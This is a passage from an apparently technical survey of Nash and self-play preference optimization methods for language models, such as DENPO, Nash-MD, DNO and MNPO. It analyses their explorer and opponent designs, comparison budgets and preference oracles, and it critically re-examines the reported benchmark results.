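Next, they set the rival π equal to the learner's previous policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, which makes the KL term zero. This is the best rival for the penalty alone, not for the whole objective. Over unrestricted policies, the objective may have no finite maximum. If the explorer makes some response more than $k$ times as likely as $\pi_{t-1}$ does, the value grows without limit as the rival's probability of that response goes to zero.

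Finally, they add a KL penalty of strength ν to keep the explorer near $\pi_{t-1}$. (They write $c$ for $k$ and $b$ for ν, letters that name responses here.) What remains is

$$\max_{\tilde\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}\right] - \nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_{t-1}).$$

This has the same form as the penalized reward objective behind DPO, with the learner's latest change in log-probability as the reward. Its solution is

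$$\hat\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}\right)^{1/\nu}.$$

With ν = 1, the explorer is the new policy itself. A larger ν puts it between the old and new policies, and a smaller ν extrapolates beyond the new policy. For example, if the last update doubled the odds of one response over another, an explorer with ν = 1/4 multiplies the old odds by 16. Nan and colleagues give no value for ν, so it's unclear how far their explorer was meant to extrapolate.

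### How much of the uncertainty search survives

Very little of the search remains. The formula contains only the learner's last two policies, so the explorer does not account for how often training has compared a response. The rival policy is now always the previous policy, whereas in ENPO it could be any candidate that fits the data.

DENPO's explorer therefore can't solve the problem that motivated ENPO. In the three-response game, the learner stays at the reference policy while every sampled response is b, so $\pi_t = \pi_{t-1}$ and the formula gives the reference policy again for every ν. Even with exact optimization, DENPO samples a or c only by chance, as INPO does.

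An explorer that extrapolates the latest update can still expose mistakes in that direction, though not in directions the learner has never tried. Suppose an update has made answers longer because the longer answers in the last batch won. The explorer gives even longer ones, and the next comparisons test whether extra length still wins. If it doesn't, the comparisons reveal this before the learner's own answers get that long. ONPO's extrapolation is similar, but it projects the latest change in win rates rather than in the policy.

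The training loss also departs from the formula. In each pair it has already collected, DENPO labels as "preferred" the response whose log-probability the last update raised more. It then trains the explorer on these labels with a DPO-style loss, which requires no new verdicts. To match the formula, the labels would have to be random, with probabilities that reflect the size of the difference between the two log-probability changes. Fixed labels record only which response gained more, and the loss keeps falling as the explorer separates each pair further. How far the explorer moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on ν.

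### The Llama 3 experiment

Nan and colleagues compared DENPO with INPO and XPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. They ran each method for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round, and repeated every run with three random seeds. A Skywork reward model provided the preferences. In each round, DENPO drew one candidate response per prompt from the learner and one from the explorer, and compared both with four responses from the current policy.

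The table shows win rates for INPO and DENPO at four step sizes, in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds. The benchmarks are AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4o mini judged the responses on both.

| Step size η | β | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 (default) | 0.0025 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
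| 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1 ± 2.6 | 52.6 ± 3.1 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 53.1 ± 2.2 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 46.3 ± 2.9 | 57.6 ± 2.9 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

The untrained model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4 on Arena-Hard, and XPO scored 47.1 and 45.3. At the default step size, DENPO was no better than INPO. As the step size grew, INPO got worse and ended up below the untrained model, while DENPO's AlpacaEval 2 score improved.

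When each method uses its best step size, which is the fairest comparison, DENPO leads by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. It also leads by 2.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2, and by 0.05 on the ten-point scale of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Nan and colleagues consider these gains unlikely to be random variation. With three runs per method, this is convincing only for the 4.6-point lead, which is more than seven standard errors. The Arena-Hard and GPT-4 Turbo margins are about 2.6 and 2.3 standard errors, just short of the usual thresholds for so few runs, and the MT-Bench margin is negligible. Although all four margins favor DENPO, they come from the same trained models and so aren't independent confirmations.

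The largest step size in the table is paired with a quarter of the default KL strength, so the experiment doesn't show whether DENPO benefits from larger steps, a weaker KL penalty or both.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

DENPO trains two policies per round, so each round takes about 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as a round of INPO. Nan and colleagues therefore also compared the methods using similar amounts of compute.

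After two rounds, DENPO with the largest step scored 56.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.7 for INPO after three, and it also did better on the other three measures. DENPO had used 320,000 generated responses and 320,000 preference queries by that point, while INPO had used 480,000 responses and 600,000 queries. These figures don't include the extra training.

To match computing time, they continued INPO's best configuration for six rounds with one seed. This took 45.9 GPU-hours, close to the 47.9 that DENPO used for three rounds:

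| Model | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO after six rounds | 45.6 | 37.8 | 6.66 | 33.8 |
| INPO's best earlier checkpoint | 54.0 | 45.2 | 7.08 | 51.8 |
| DENPO after three rounds | 57.9 | 46.5 | 7.08 | 54.0 |

Comparing DENPO with INPO's final model makes DENPO's advantage look much larger than it is. INPO got worse with longer training, as it did in Liu and colleagues' long runs, and a developer would have kept the earlier checkpoint. Against that checkpoint, DENPO leads by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, 1.2 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 2.2 points on Arena-Hard, and the two tie on MT-Bench. These figures come from one seed, and the 1.2-point and 2.2-point leads are about the size of the variation between seeds.

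With the same seed and a similar amount of compute, XPO scored lower than DENPO on AlpacaEval 2. XPO scored 45.7 after three rounds and 37.7 GPU-hours, while DENPO scored 57.4 after two rounds and 31.3 GPU-hours.

### Stabilizer or explorer?

Nan and colleagues attribute DENPO's results to stabilization and exploration together. They did not test either one alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explorer contributed. DENPO also differs from INPO in other ways. INPO kept only the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest difference in reward, whereas DENPO trained on every prompt.

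The losses also set different targets. INPO's loss pushes the log-odds of every pair toward a change of η/2, which is over 500 at the largest step. DENPO's target is proportional to the difference between two estimated win rates. If the reward model always picks the higher-scoring response and every ranking of the six responses is equally likely, DENPO's target is zero a third of the time, because the two candidates beat the same number of comparators. This alone could make large steps safer.

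The pattern across step sizes suggests that DENPO helps by stabilizing training. INPO fell below the untrained model, which is a failure of optimization rather than discovery, since a learner that merely missed good responses would stay where it was. A penalty for moving away from the last policy is an obvious remedy. But if the penalty only shortened the steps, DENPO should match INPO at a well-chosen step size, and it beat INPO's best result by 4.6 points on one measure. Something else may have helped, such as the explorer, the averaging over four comparators or the weaker KL penalty. INPO's scores were also still rising as the step size shrank to the smallest one tested, so an even smaller step might have done better.

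The timing of DENPO's gains is only weak evidence that the explorer helps. At the largest step, DENPO trailed INPO on both AlpacaEval measures after the first round and led on all four measures after the second. Both of DENPO's candidates come from the reference policy in the first round, so the explorer can't have had any effect until the second. But the other differences between the methods could also take more than one round to improve results. Running DENPO with the explorer's response replaced by a second draw from the learner would distinguish between these explanations.

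The experiment also can't test how the learner handles cyclic preferences, because comparisons based on a reward model's scores can't form cycles. With cyclic preferences, a response that beats everything in the data can still lose to one the learner hasn't tried. Testing this case would require an oracle that judges pairs directly and whose preferences are known to contain cycles.

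## Do simpler ways of varying the opponent help?

DENPO still trains a second policy. Cheaper methods keep one learner and change only where the responses in each comparison come from.

This choice affects more than coverage. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO that does without Bradley-Terry scores. If every training pair consists of two independent draws from a sampling distribution μ, the exact IPO solution is

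$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \mu)}{\beta}\right).$$

(In the paper's notation, β is the inverse of the KL strength.) This is the best KL-penalized reply to μ, so the source of the training responses acts as the opponent.

Suppose response c beats b and d 60% of the time each, b beats d 95% of the time, and the reference policy is uniform. If the sampler gives all three equally often, b has an average win rate of 61.7% and c only 56.7%, so IPO favors b even though c beats every other response. c has the higher average once d makes up less than 22% of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution ranks it first, but that no single distribution does this for every table of preferences. The distributions in their proof favor the better responses, which a well-trained model tends to do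 anyway.

### Mixing in the reference policy

In Nash-MD's geometric mixture, $w$ is the weight on the reference policy, so $w = 0$ gives self-play and $w = 1$ gives a fixed opponent.

The mixture brings back answers that have become less likely under the current policy, but rarely those whose probability has fallen close to zero. For example, if an answer has a probability of 10% under the reference policy and one in a million under the current policy, the mixed opponent with $w = 0.125$ gives it about four times in a million. Drawing one opponent response in eight directly from the reference policy would produce it 1.25% of the time, about 3,000 times as often.

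Mixtures of this kind rarely sample an answer that is rare under both policies. In the three-response game where INPO gets stuck, the learner is still at the reference policy, so the mixture equals the reference policy for every $w$.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested several values of $w$ by training models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with human raters on about 78% of a set of clear-cut test pairs, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size. The policies were smaller T5X models, all trained for 10,000 steps from the same fine-tuned summarizer, which was also the reference policy. The game-based runs used β = 0.008.

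A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the trained policies on 2,000 pairs of summaries per match. The table gives each policy's win rate in percent, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points. The last two rows are for Nash-EMA, a variant described below.

| Training opponent | against the starting model | against the reward-trained policy | against the self-play policy | against the fixed-opponent policy |
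|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy ($w = 0$) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 78.9 |
| Mixture, $w = 0.125$ | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 83.7 |
| Mixture, $w = 0.25$ | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 80.4 |
| Mixture, $w = 0.375$ | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 81.3 |
| Mixture, $w = 0.5$ | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 83.9 |
| Mixture, $w = 0.625$ | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 79.0 |
| Mixture, $w = 0.75$ | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| Reference policy ($w = 1$) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
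| Parameter average, 0.999 | 97.0 | 46.8 | 44.5 | 74.3 |
| Parameter average, 0.9995 | 96.1 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 64.0 |

The policy trained with $w = 0.125$ beat every other policy in the experiment. At $w = 0.25$ the policy only tied with self-play, though the settings on either side won, so Munos and colleagues' conclusion that weights from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently do better than either extreme is a little too strong. The dip has no obvious cause and probably reflects differences between training runs, which the margin of error doesn't cover. If a rerun can move a result by several points, the 59.2% is less reliable than it looks. The lead over self-play is also smaller, at 54.7%, when the training preference model is the judge and the KL penalty is included. The experiment shows much more clearly that a large $w$ does harm.

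The policy trained only against the reference policy did worst, even against the reference policy itself. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model. But under that same preference model, with the penalty included, it scored 93.3% against the starting model, while the self-play policy scored 98.1%. A policy that had exploited the preference model should have done better on the objective it was trained to maximize. A more likely explanation is that once nearly every summary beats a weak fixed opponent, good and very good summaries earn almost the same reward.

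Munos and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They caution that the comparison with reward-based training isn't fair, since the two approaches depend on different learned models, and that PaLM 2 only stands in for human judges. They also used the same settings for all the game-based methods, which they think may explain why some of their results differ from those of Calandriello and colleagues, who tuned each method separately. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers one narrow task and models far smaller than those in current use.

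### Letting the mixture fade

One of the two extensions Munos and colleagues propose is to shrink $w$ towards zero during training. A constant share of a fixed opponent changes what the learner converges to. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose there is no KL penalty, and the learner plays itself 80% of the time and an opponent that always plays rock the other 20%. Training can settle only when this combined opponent plays all three moves equally often, so the learner must play rock one sixth of the time and paper and scissors five twelfths each. Scissors wins 62.5% of the time against that policy, counting a tie as half a win.

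Nash-MD's theorem avoids this bias because its mixing weight is ηβ, which shrinks with the step size. On the theorem's schedule, the weight is $2/(t+2)$ at update $t$. It falls to 0.125 by update 14 and to 0.01 by update 198, so nearly all of a long run would be self-play. The experiment kept $w$ constant for all 10,000 steps. (Its steps are single gradient steps and the theorem's are exact updates, so the counts aren't directly comparable.)

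A fading mixture would remove the bias, but how much it would help in practice is harder to predict. If a mixed opponent helps mainly by steadying the early training steps, fading it out loses nothing. If it helps by stopping the policy from drifting later, a policy trained with a vanishing $w$ should end up close to the self-play policy, which lost to the policy trained with $w = 0.125$. A sweep over constant weights can't distinguish these cases.

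### Past checkpoints and averaged parameters

Their other proposal is to mix the current policy with past checkpoints. The idea goes back to fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. When preferences are cyclic, old policies are useful opponents because they test whether the learner can still beat answers it has moved away from. But they can only supply answers that some earlier version already gave. Using them also requires storing each checkpoint and generating text from it.

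Nash-EMA avoids the storage by averaging weights instead of policies. Its opponent is one network whose weights are an exponential moving average of the learner's past weights. An averaging factor of 0.999 gives the past weights an average age of about 1,000 steps, and a factor of 0.9995 gives about 2,000. A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the averaged network may not behave like a mixture of the old policies.

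In the summarization experiment, both Nash-EMA learners lost to plain self-play. With an averaging factor of 0.9995, the averaged network beat the learner that had trained against it 65.9% of the time and roughly tied with the self-play policy. This hints that averaging weights may be more useful for producing a final model than for producing an opponent, but with a factor of 0.999, the averaged network was no better than its learner.

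### Comparing the best sample with the worst

Liu and colleagues made another simple change in their INPO runs: they sampled $n$ responses to each prompt and trained only on the best and the worst. If responses have a consistent ranking, the best of five lies on average at the 83rd percentile of the model's output and the worst at the 17th. This gap of 67 percentile points is twice the average gap between two random responses, so the preference judgments are clearer.

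In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of clearer preferences separately from the effect of new responses. They ran DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and scored answers. One run used all 63,000 answer pairs, and the other used only the 42,000 whose scores differed by at least one point out of ten. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.6% with the filtered set and 9.6% with the full set. This difference amounts to about 16 of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so it is suggestive at most. The filtered run also needed a third less training.

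Like the tournament that Ye and colleagues ran, selection can't add answers that the model doesn't sample. It also discards close comparisons, which a learner needs once most of its answers are good. Picking extremes is also a problem when the judge is unreliable, because a response that the judge overrates is more likely to be ranked first.

### Direct Nash Optimization: answers from a stronger model

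A stronger model can supply answers that the learner would almost never find, but INPO's loss can't use them because it needs both responses to come from the current policy. Like ENPO, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) avoids this restriction by estimating each response's win rate against the current policy, $r_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$. It then fits the new policy so that

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right]\right) \approx \sigma\big(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)\big).$$

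The target is the same wherever $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from, so one of them can be a teacher's answer. But the error bound that Rosset and colleagues prove is best when the training responses resemble those of the updated policy, which favors the model's own samples over a teacher's.

The version used in training replaces the target above with 1, which turns the loss into DPO with the current policy as the reference policy. This is a rough approximation, because win rates lie between zero and one, so the target never exceeds σ(1), or 0.73. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner makes the approximation less rough.

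The learner was Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the teacher was GPT-4-Turbo. Each of three rounds used a different third of UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts. For every prompt, the learner gave five responses and the teacher gave one, and GPT-4-Turbo then scored all six on a six-point scale. A preferred response had to score 5 or 6, and the rejected one had to score at least two points less, or at least one point less if the preferred response was the learner's own. Later rounds also reused some older pairs to keep the model from repeating faults it had already corrected.

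Rosset and colleagues compared DNO with several variants. SPIN, a method by Chen and colleagues (2024, not the group above), skips the judging and always treats the teacher's answer as the better one. DNO-Restrictive judges the answers but keeps only pairs that the teacher won. DNO-Lookahead pools the pairs from all three DNO rounds and trains on them from the start in a single pass. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

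| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0 | 10.8 | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 18.2 | 19.5 | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN | 16.1 | 16.2 | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 19.2 | 21.6 | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO-Lookahead | 18.3 | 18.6 | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO | 25.0 | 22.6 | 2,228 | 7.48 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that a model must also learn from the cases in which its own answer beats the teacher's. By the third round, such cases made up 64% of the new pairs. But DNO's lead over DNO-Restrictive shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.0 once the benchmark corrects for length, and the two are level on MT-Bench. Most of the lead seems to come from longer answers. DNO also collected about three times as many new pairs, roughly 214,000 compared with 70,000, so even the remaining point may come from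 the extra data rather than from including the model's wins.

The evidence against automatically labeling the teacher the winner is stronger. DNO-Restrictive beats SPIN by 5.4 points after the length correction, although SPIN does slightly better on MT-Bench. DNO-Lookahead reuses DNO's pairs but loses four points after the length correction, which suggests that the timing of comparisons in training matters as well as the choice of comparisons. MT-Bench again gives the opposite ranking, but it has only 80 questions.

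All of these variants keep the teacher's answers, so we can't tell from them how much a teacher adds to self-play. The teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, also scored the training data, judged AlpacaEval 2 and wrote the answers that the models had to beat there. Training on its answers and scores could raise the win rate without making the model better by any other judge's standards. In a run with ten times as many prompts and six rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose to 33.1%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 after the second round to 6.97 after the sixth.

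A teacher solves the coverage problem only where its own answers are good, and the developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to use as a teacher. Like the DENPO experiment, this one relies on scores, so it can't test cyclic preferences.

### A population of opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent gives too narrow a view of varied human preferences. (They are not the group behind greedy sampling.) Their method, MNPO, defines a game with $n$ policies in which player $i$ maximizes

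$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_i \succ \{y_j\}_{j \ne i})\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The oracle judges one response against a whole group. When all the players use the same policy, each wins one time in $n$. To solve the game, Wu and colleagues start from the update

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} P(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)})\Big),$$

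which replaces the verdict on a group with an average of ordinary pairwise win rates. This gives up most of what the extra players could add. If all the players start as the same model, they stay identical, and the formula reduces to self-play without a penalty. The destination doesn't change either. With averaged pairwise win rates, a policy that is the best penalized reply to many copies of itself is also the best reply to one copy, which makes it the two-player Nash policy.

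The practical version takes its population from the learner's own past. It trains the policy so that

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \sum_{j=0}^{n-2} \lambda_j \log \frac{\pi_{t-j}(y^+)}{\pi_{t-j}(y^-)}$$

matches a target gap, where the weights $\lambda_j$ set the influence of each past policy. This looks like the mixture with past checkpoints that Munos and colleagues proposed, but the past policies don't generate any responses. Every new response comes from the current policy. The "opponents" hold the learner near a weighted geometric average of its earlier versions, and they add no new comparisons.

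Wu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the oracle and GPT-5-mini as the judge on the benchmarks:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |

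Only MNPO's Arena-Hard lead over INPO, 4.2 points or about 21 of 500 prompts, is large enough to be interesting. But the scores on that benchmark are odd, because the trained 9-billion-parameter model also scored higher than GPT-5, which got 41.4. On seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, MNPO's average is 0.8 points higher than INPO's, and nearly all of that difference comes from one test of graduate-level science questions. Only MNPO scored above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but its 3.33% is one problem out of 30.

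The number of opponents can hardly explain much of the gain. INPO already anchors its updates to both the current policy and the reference policy. In the first round, the only policy available to MNPO is the starting model, and in the second, the two available policies are the ones INPO uses. MNPO can't add an opponent that INPO lacks until the third round, when it can add just one, the policy from the end of the first round. The opponents supply no new data, so data from them can't explain the gain either. That leaves the weights on the anchors, the target gap and the tuning, which Wu and colleagues describe as critical and as different from one round to the next. Comparing complete methods can't separate the effects of these factors. One reward model gave all the training preferences, so the result also doesn't test the claim that more players capture disagreement among raters.

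### How repeated sampling narrows a policy

When the learner supplies its own training responses, each round affects what the next can teach. Chen and colleagues model this loop for IPO with two settings. The reference policy follows the current policy to a degree α, and a share λ of the training responses comes from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha} \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \mu_t)\big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

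With α = 1 − ηβ and λ = 1, this is the mirror descent update of penalized self-play.

For cyclic preferences, sampling some responses from a fixed source makes training more stable. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, taking half the responses from a uniform fixed source raises the largest stable step size from about 0.24 to about 0.96. The uniform source doesn't shift the result because it is the Nash policy, but a source that favored rock would, as in the earlier example.

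When preferences have a consistent ranking, the policy tends to concentrate on the top response. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 60% of the time, and both beat a large set of poor responses more than 99% of the time. If 90% of the samples are poor and the rest are split evenly between the two good responses, the good ones differ in win rate by only 1.2 percentage points. With β = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, IPO's policy favors response 1 over response 2 by odds of about 3.3 to 1. If only half of the samples are poor, the difference grows to 5.1 points and the odds to about 166 to 1. Self-play reduces the share of poor samples on its own, because the learner soon stops producing them, and best-of-$n$ selection should reduce it faster.

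Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference policy follows the learner completely (α = 1), the policy ends up always giving the top response. A fixed anchor prevents complete collapse, but their bound on the remaining diversity depends on λη/(1 − α), which equals λ/β in the mirror descent notation. The anchor is therefore weak at the values of β used in published runs. A small β would also concentrate the policy if every training response came from a fixed source, so on-policy sampling is only part of the cause.

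They checked these predictions by simulation, without training a language model. They built preference tables for four responses at a time from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. Larger values of α and ηλ produced stronger oscillation in the 118 cyclic tables and lower diversity in the 4,924 tables with a strong consistent ranking. The cycles are partly artificial because the simulation compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, so one answer might beat another on correctness and then lose to a third on brevity.

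If one response really beats all the others, always giving it is the Nash policy of the unpenalized game, so concentration isn't necessarily a failure. It becomes a problem if the judge is wrong or if users want varied answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) note in *LLM Probability Concentration* that aligned models often produce outputs with little diversity, though their observation is about alignment in general, not any particular way of sampling.

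Self-play also has less to learn from when a policy concentrates on one kind of answer. If the policy gives that kind 99% of the time, only about 2% of random pairs contrast it with another kind. Drawing five responses and comparing the best with the worst raises this to about 5%.

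## How many comparisons does training need, and who makes them?

Picking the best and worst of several responses also takes comparisons. $K$ responses to one prompt form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so judging every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight responses and 120 for sixteen. With eight responses, each is compared with seven others sampled from the current policy. The fraction of those comparisons it wins is an unbiased estimate of its win rate against that policy, which self-play updates use. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of up to 0.19.

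INPO's loss can work with far fewer comparisons. It needs only one for each pair of independently drawn responses, so eight responses require four comparisons. Most practical methods use more to get a clearer signal than random pairs give.

### Knockouts, anchors and comparators

In their INPO runs, Zhang and colleagues used a knockout tournament whenever a preference model was the judge. The tournament first splits the eight responses to a prompt into four pairs and compares the two responses in each. It then takes three comparisons to find the best of the four winners and another three to find the worst of the four losers. An eleventh comparison checks the best against the worst, and training uses the pair only if the best wins. Excluding that check, a tournament among $K$ responses takes $3K/2 - 2$ comparisons when $K$ is a power of two, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion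 to $K$ rather than $K^2$.

A knockout tournament depends heavily on individual judgments. If the best response beats each of the others 70% of the time, it wins three matches in a row only 34% of the time. The six responses in the middle also end up almost unranked.

When preferences are cyclic, the first-round pairings in a knockout tournament can decide the winner. Suppose response a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and all three beat d. Whichever of the three meets d in the first round wins the tournament, because the one response that could beat it loses the other first-round match. Judging all six pairs would show a three-way tie between a, b and c.

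A fixed anchor needs even fewer comparisons. In *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different group from INPO's, the anchor is the response the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Every other response is compared only with the anchor. These comparisons separate two responses poorly if both beat the anchor. They also can't reveal a cycle among the responses, which is the same weakness that XPO's fixed comparator has in a preference game.

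DENPO uses eight queries per prompt to compare each of two candidates with the same four responses from the current policy. Each win rate is estimated from four comparisons, so it can take only five values and has a standard error of up to 0.25. DENPO doesn't rank responses or compare the two candidates with each other. In principle, it doesn't need the direct comparison, because the mirror descent update depends only on win rates against the current policy.

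| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 responses | For 16 responses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | nothing about the sampled responses except repeat verdicts |
| Knockout for best and worst | 10 | 22 | the order of the rest |
| Anchor from within the group | 7 | 15 | direct comparisons between the other responses |
| Anchor, then one knockout | 14 | 30 | most direct comparisons |
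| Separate pairs | 4 | 8 | any link between pairs |

### ENPO's million queries

ENPO, the theoretical method behind DENPO, needs far more. In the schedule that Nan and colleagues use for their regret bound, round $t$ adds $t$ pairs of responses. By then the dataset holds $1 + 2 + \dots + t = t(t+1)/2$ pairs, or $t(t+1)$ responses. ENPO compares each of them with $t$ new draws from the latest policy, which makes

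$$t(t+1) \times t = t^2(t+1)$$

queries in one round. At round 100 this is $10{,}000 \times 101 = 1{,}010{,}000$, and the first 100 rounds together take about 25.8 million.

About 98% of ENPO's queries in round 100 concern responses from earlier rounds, which have to be judged again because the policy has changed. Methods that fit a preference model, such as BENPO, avoid these repeat queries because a comparison between two responses stays valid when the policy changes.

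DENPO makes eight queries per prompt, or 160,000 per round with 20,000 prompts. ENPO's schedule doesn't reach that number until round 54, and its first three rounds would take only 50 queries in total. The theorem applies to many rounds that start tiny and keep growing, but the experiment used three large ones. DENPO saves queries by never judging old responses again, a shortcut the regret bound doesn't cover. Nan and colleagues think better sampling could reduce ENPO's batches, but did not try to optimize them.

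Even the practical number of comparisons is large for human raters. If each comparison takes one minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need four years to make the 480,000 comparisons in DENPO's three rounds. The hundredth round of ENPO alone would take that person more than eight years.

### Four kinds of preference oracle

The INPO, DENPO and Direct Nash Optimization runs all used automatic judges instead of people. Preference oracles differ in price and in whether the order of the responses can affect their judgments. In a preference game, the two win probabilities for a pair must add up to one. Swapping the order of the responses must therefore not change which one the oracle favors or by how much, but only one common type of oracle guarantees this.

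| Oracle | Cost | Noise | Effect of order | Do the two orders fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | a paid reading of both responses | raters disagree with one another and make mistakes | possible | only on average, if the order is random |
| Trained preference model | one pass over both responses | fixed errors, likely to be worst far from its training data | possible | only if one averages both orders |
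| Prompted language model | a long reading, often with a written judgment | random variation between runs, and a taste for length | a known problem | only if one combines both orders |
| Reward model | one pass over each response | fixed errors, including any cycle it can't represent | none | always |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a reward model into a preference oracle. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of their score difference, so the two probabilities add up to exactly one. Ranking eight responses takes only eight scores. With the reward model as the judge, INPO took the responses with the highest and lowest scores. Nan and colleagues count two judge evaluations for every pairwise query, which gives 20 per prompt for INPO and 16 for DENPO. Since their judge scores each response separately, storing the scores would reduce these numbers to eight and six.

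The cheaper oracle may give worse training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a reward model and with a pairwise preference model as the judge:

| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
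| INPO | reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

The preference model did better in every comparison, although the difference for iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is negligible. Greater accuracy would produce this pattern, and it is a more likely explanation than cycles in the preferences. Iterative DPO assumes every response has a score, so it can't make proper use of a cycle, yet it gained 5.4 points on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 70% for Bradley-Terry reward models, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

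### Why both orders double the cost

The order in which a pairwise judge reads two responses can affect its verdict. Suppose a preference model gives y a 70% chance of beating y′ when y comes first, and gives y′ a 50% chance of beating y when y′ comes first. These probabilities add up to 1.2. Averaging the two estimates of y's chances, 0.70 and 1 − 0.50, gives 0.60, and the same calculation for y′ gives 0.40. The probabilities now add up to 1, as the theory requires, but the model has to evaluate every pair twice.

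Another remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair once, in random order, which takes half as many queries as asking in both orders. If the judge always picks whichever response comes first, asking once gives a random result, while asking in both orders reveals a tie. Over many pairs, the two methods give the same average. Asking in both orders is more valuable in a knockout, where a single verdict can eliminate a good response.

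INPO's basic version partly avoids bias from response order, because both responses come from the same policy and neither position tends to hold the better one. Order matters more when the learner's response always comes first and an opponent's response, from another source, comes second. If coming first raised every response's win rate by the same amount, the mirror descent update would not change, because its normalization cancels any constant. But order probably sways a judge more when two responses are close. Suppose coming first adds 10 points to the win rate of a response that should win 50% of the time and only 2 points to that of one that should win 90%. The measured difference between them shrinks from 40 points to 32.

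### ArenaRL: ranking by tournament

ArenaRL combines these choices to train for open-ended tasks, such as planning a trip or writing a research report with web search. The usual alternative is GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and has a judge score each one separately. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

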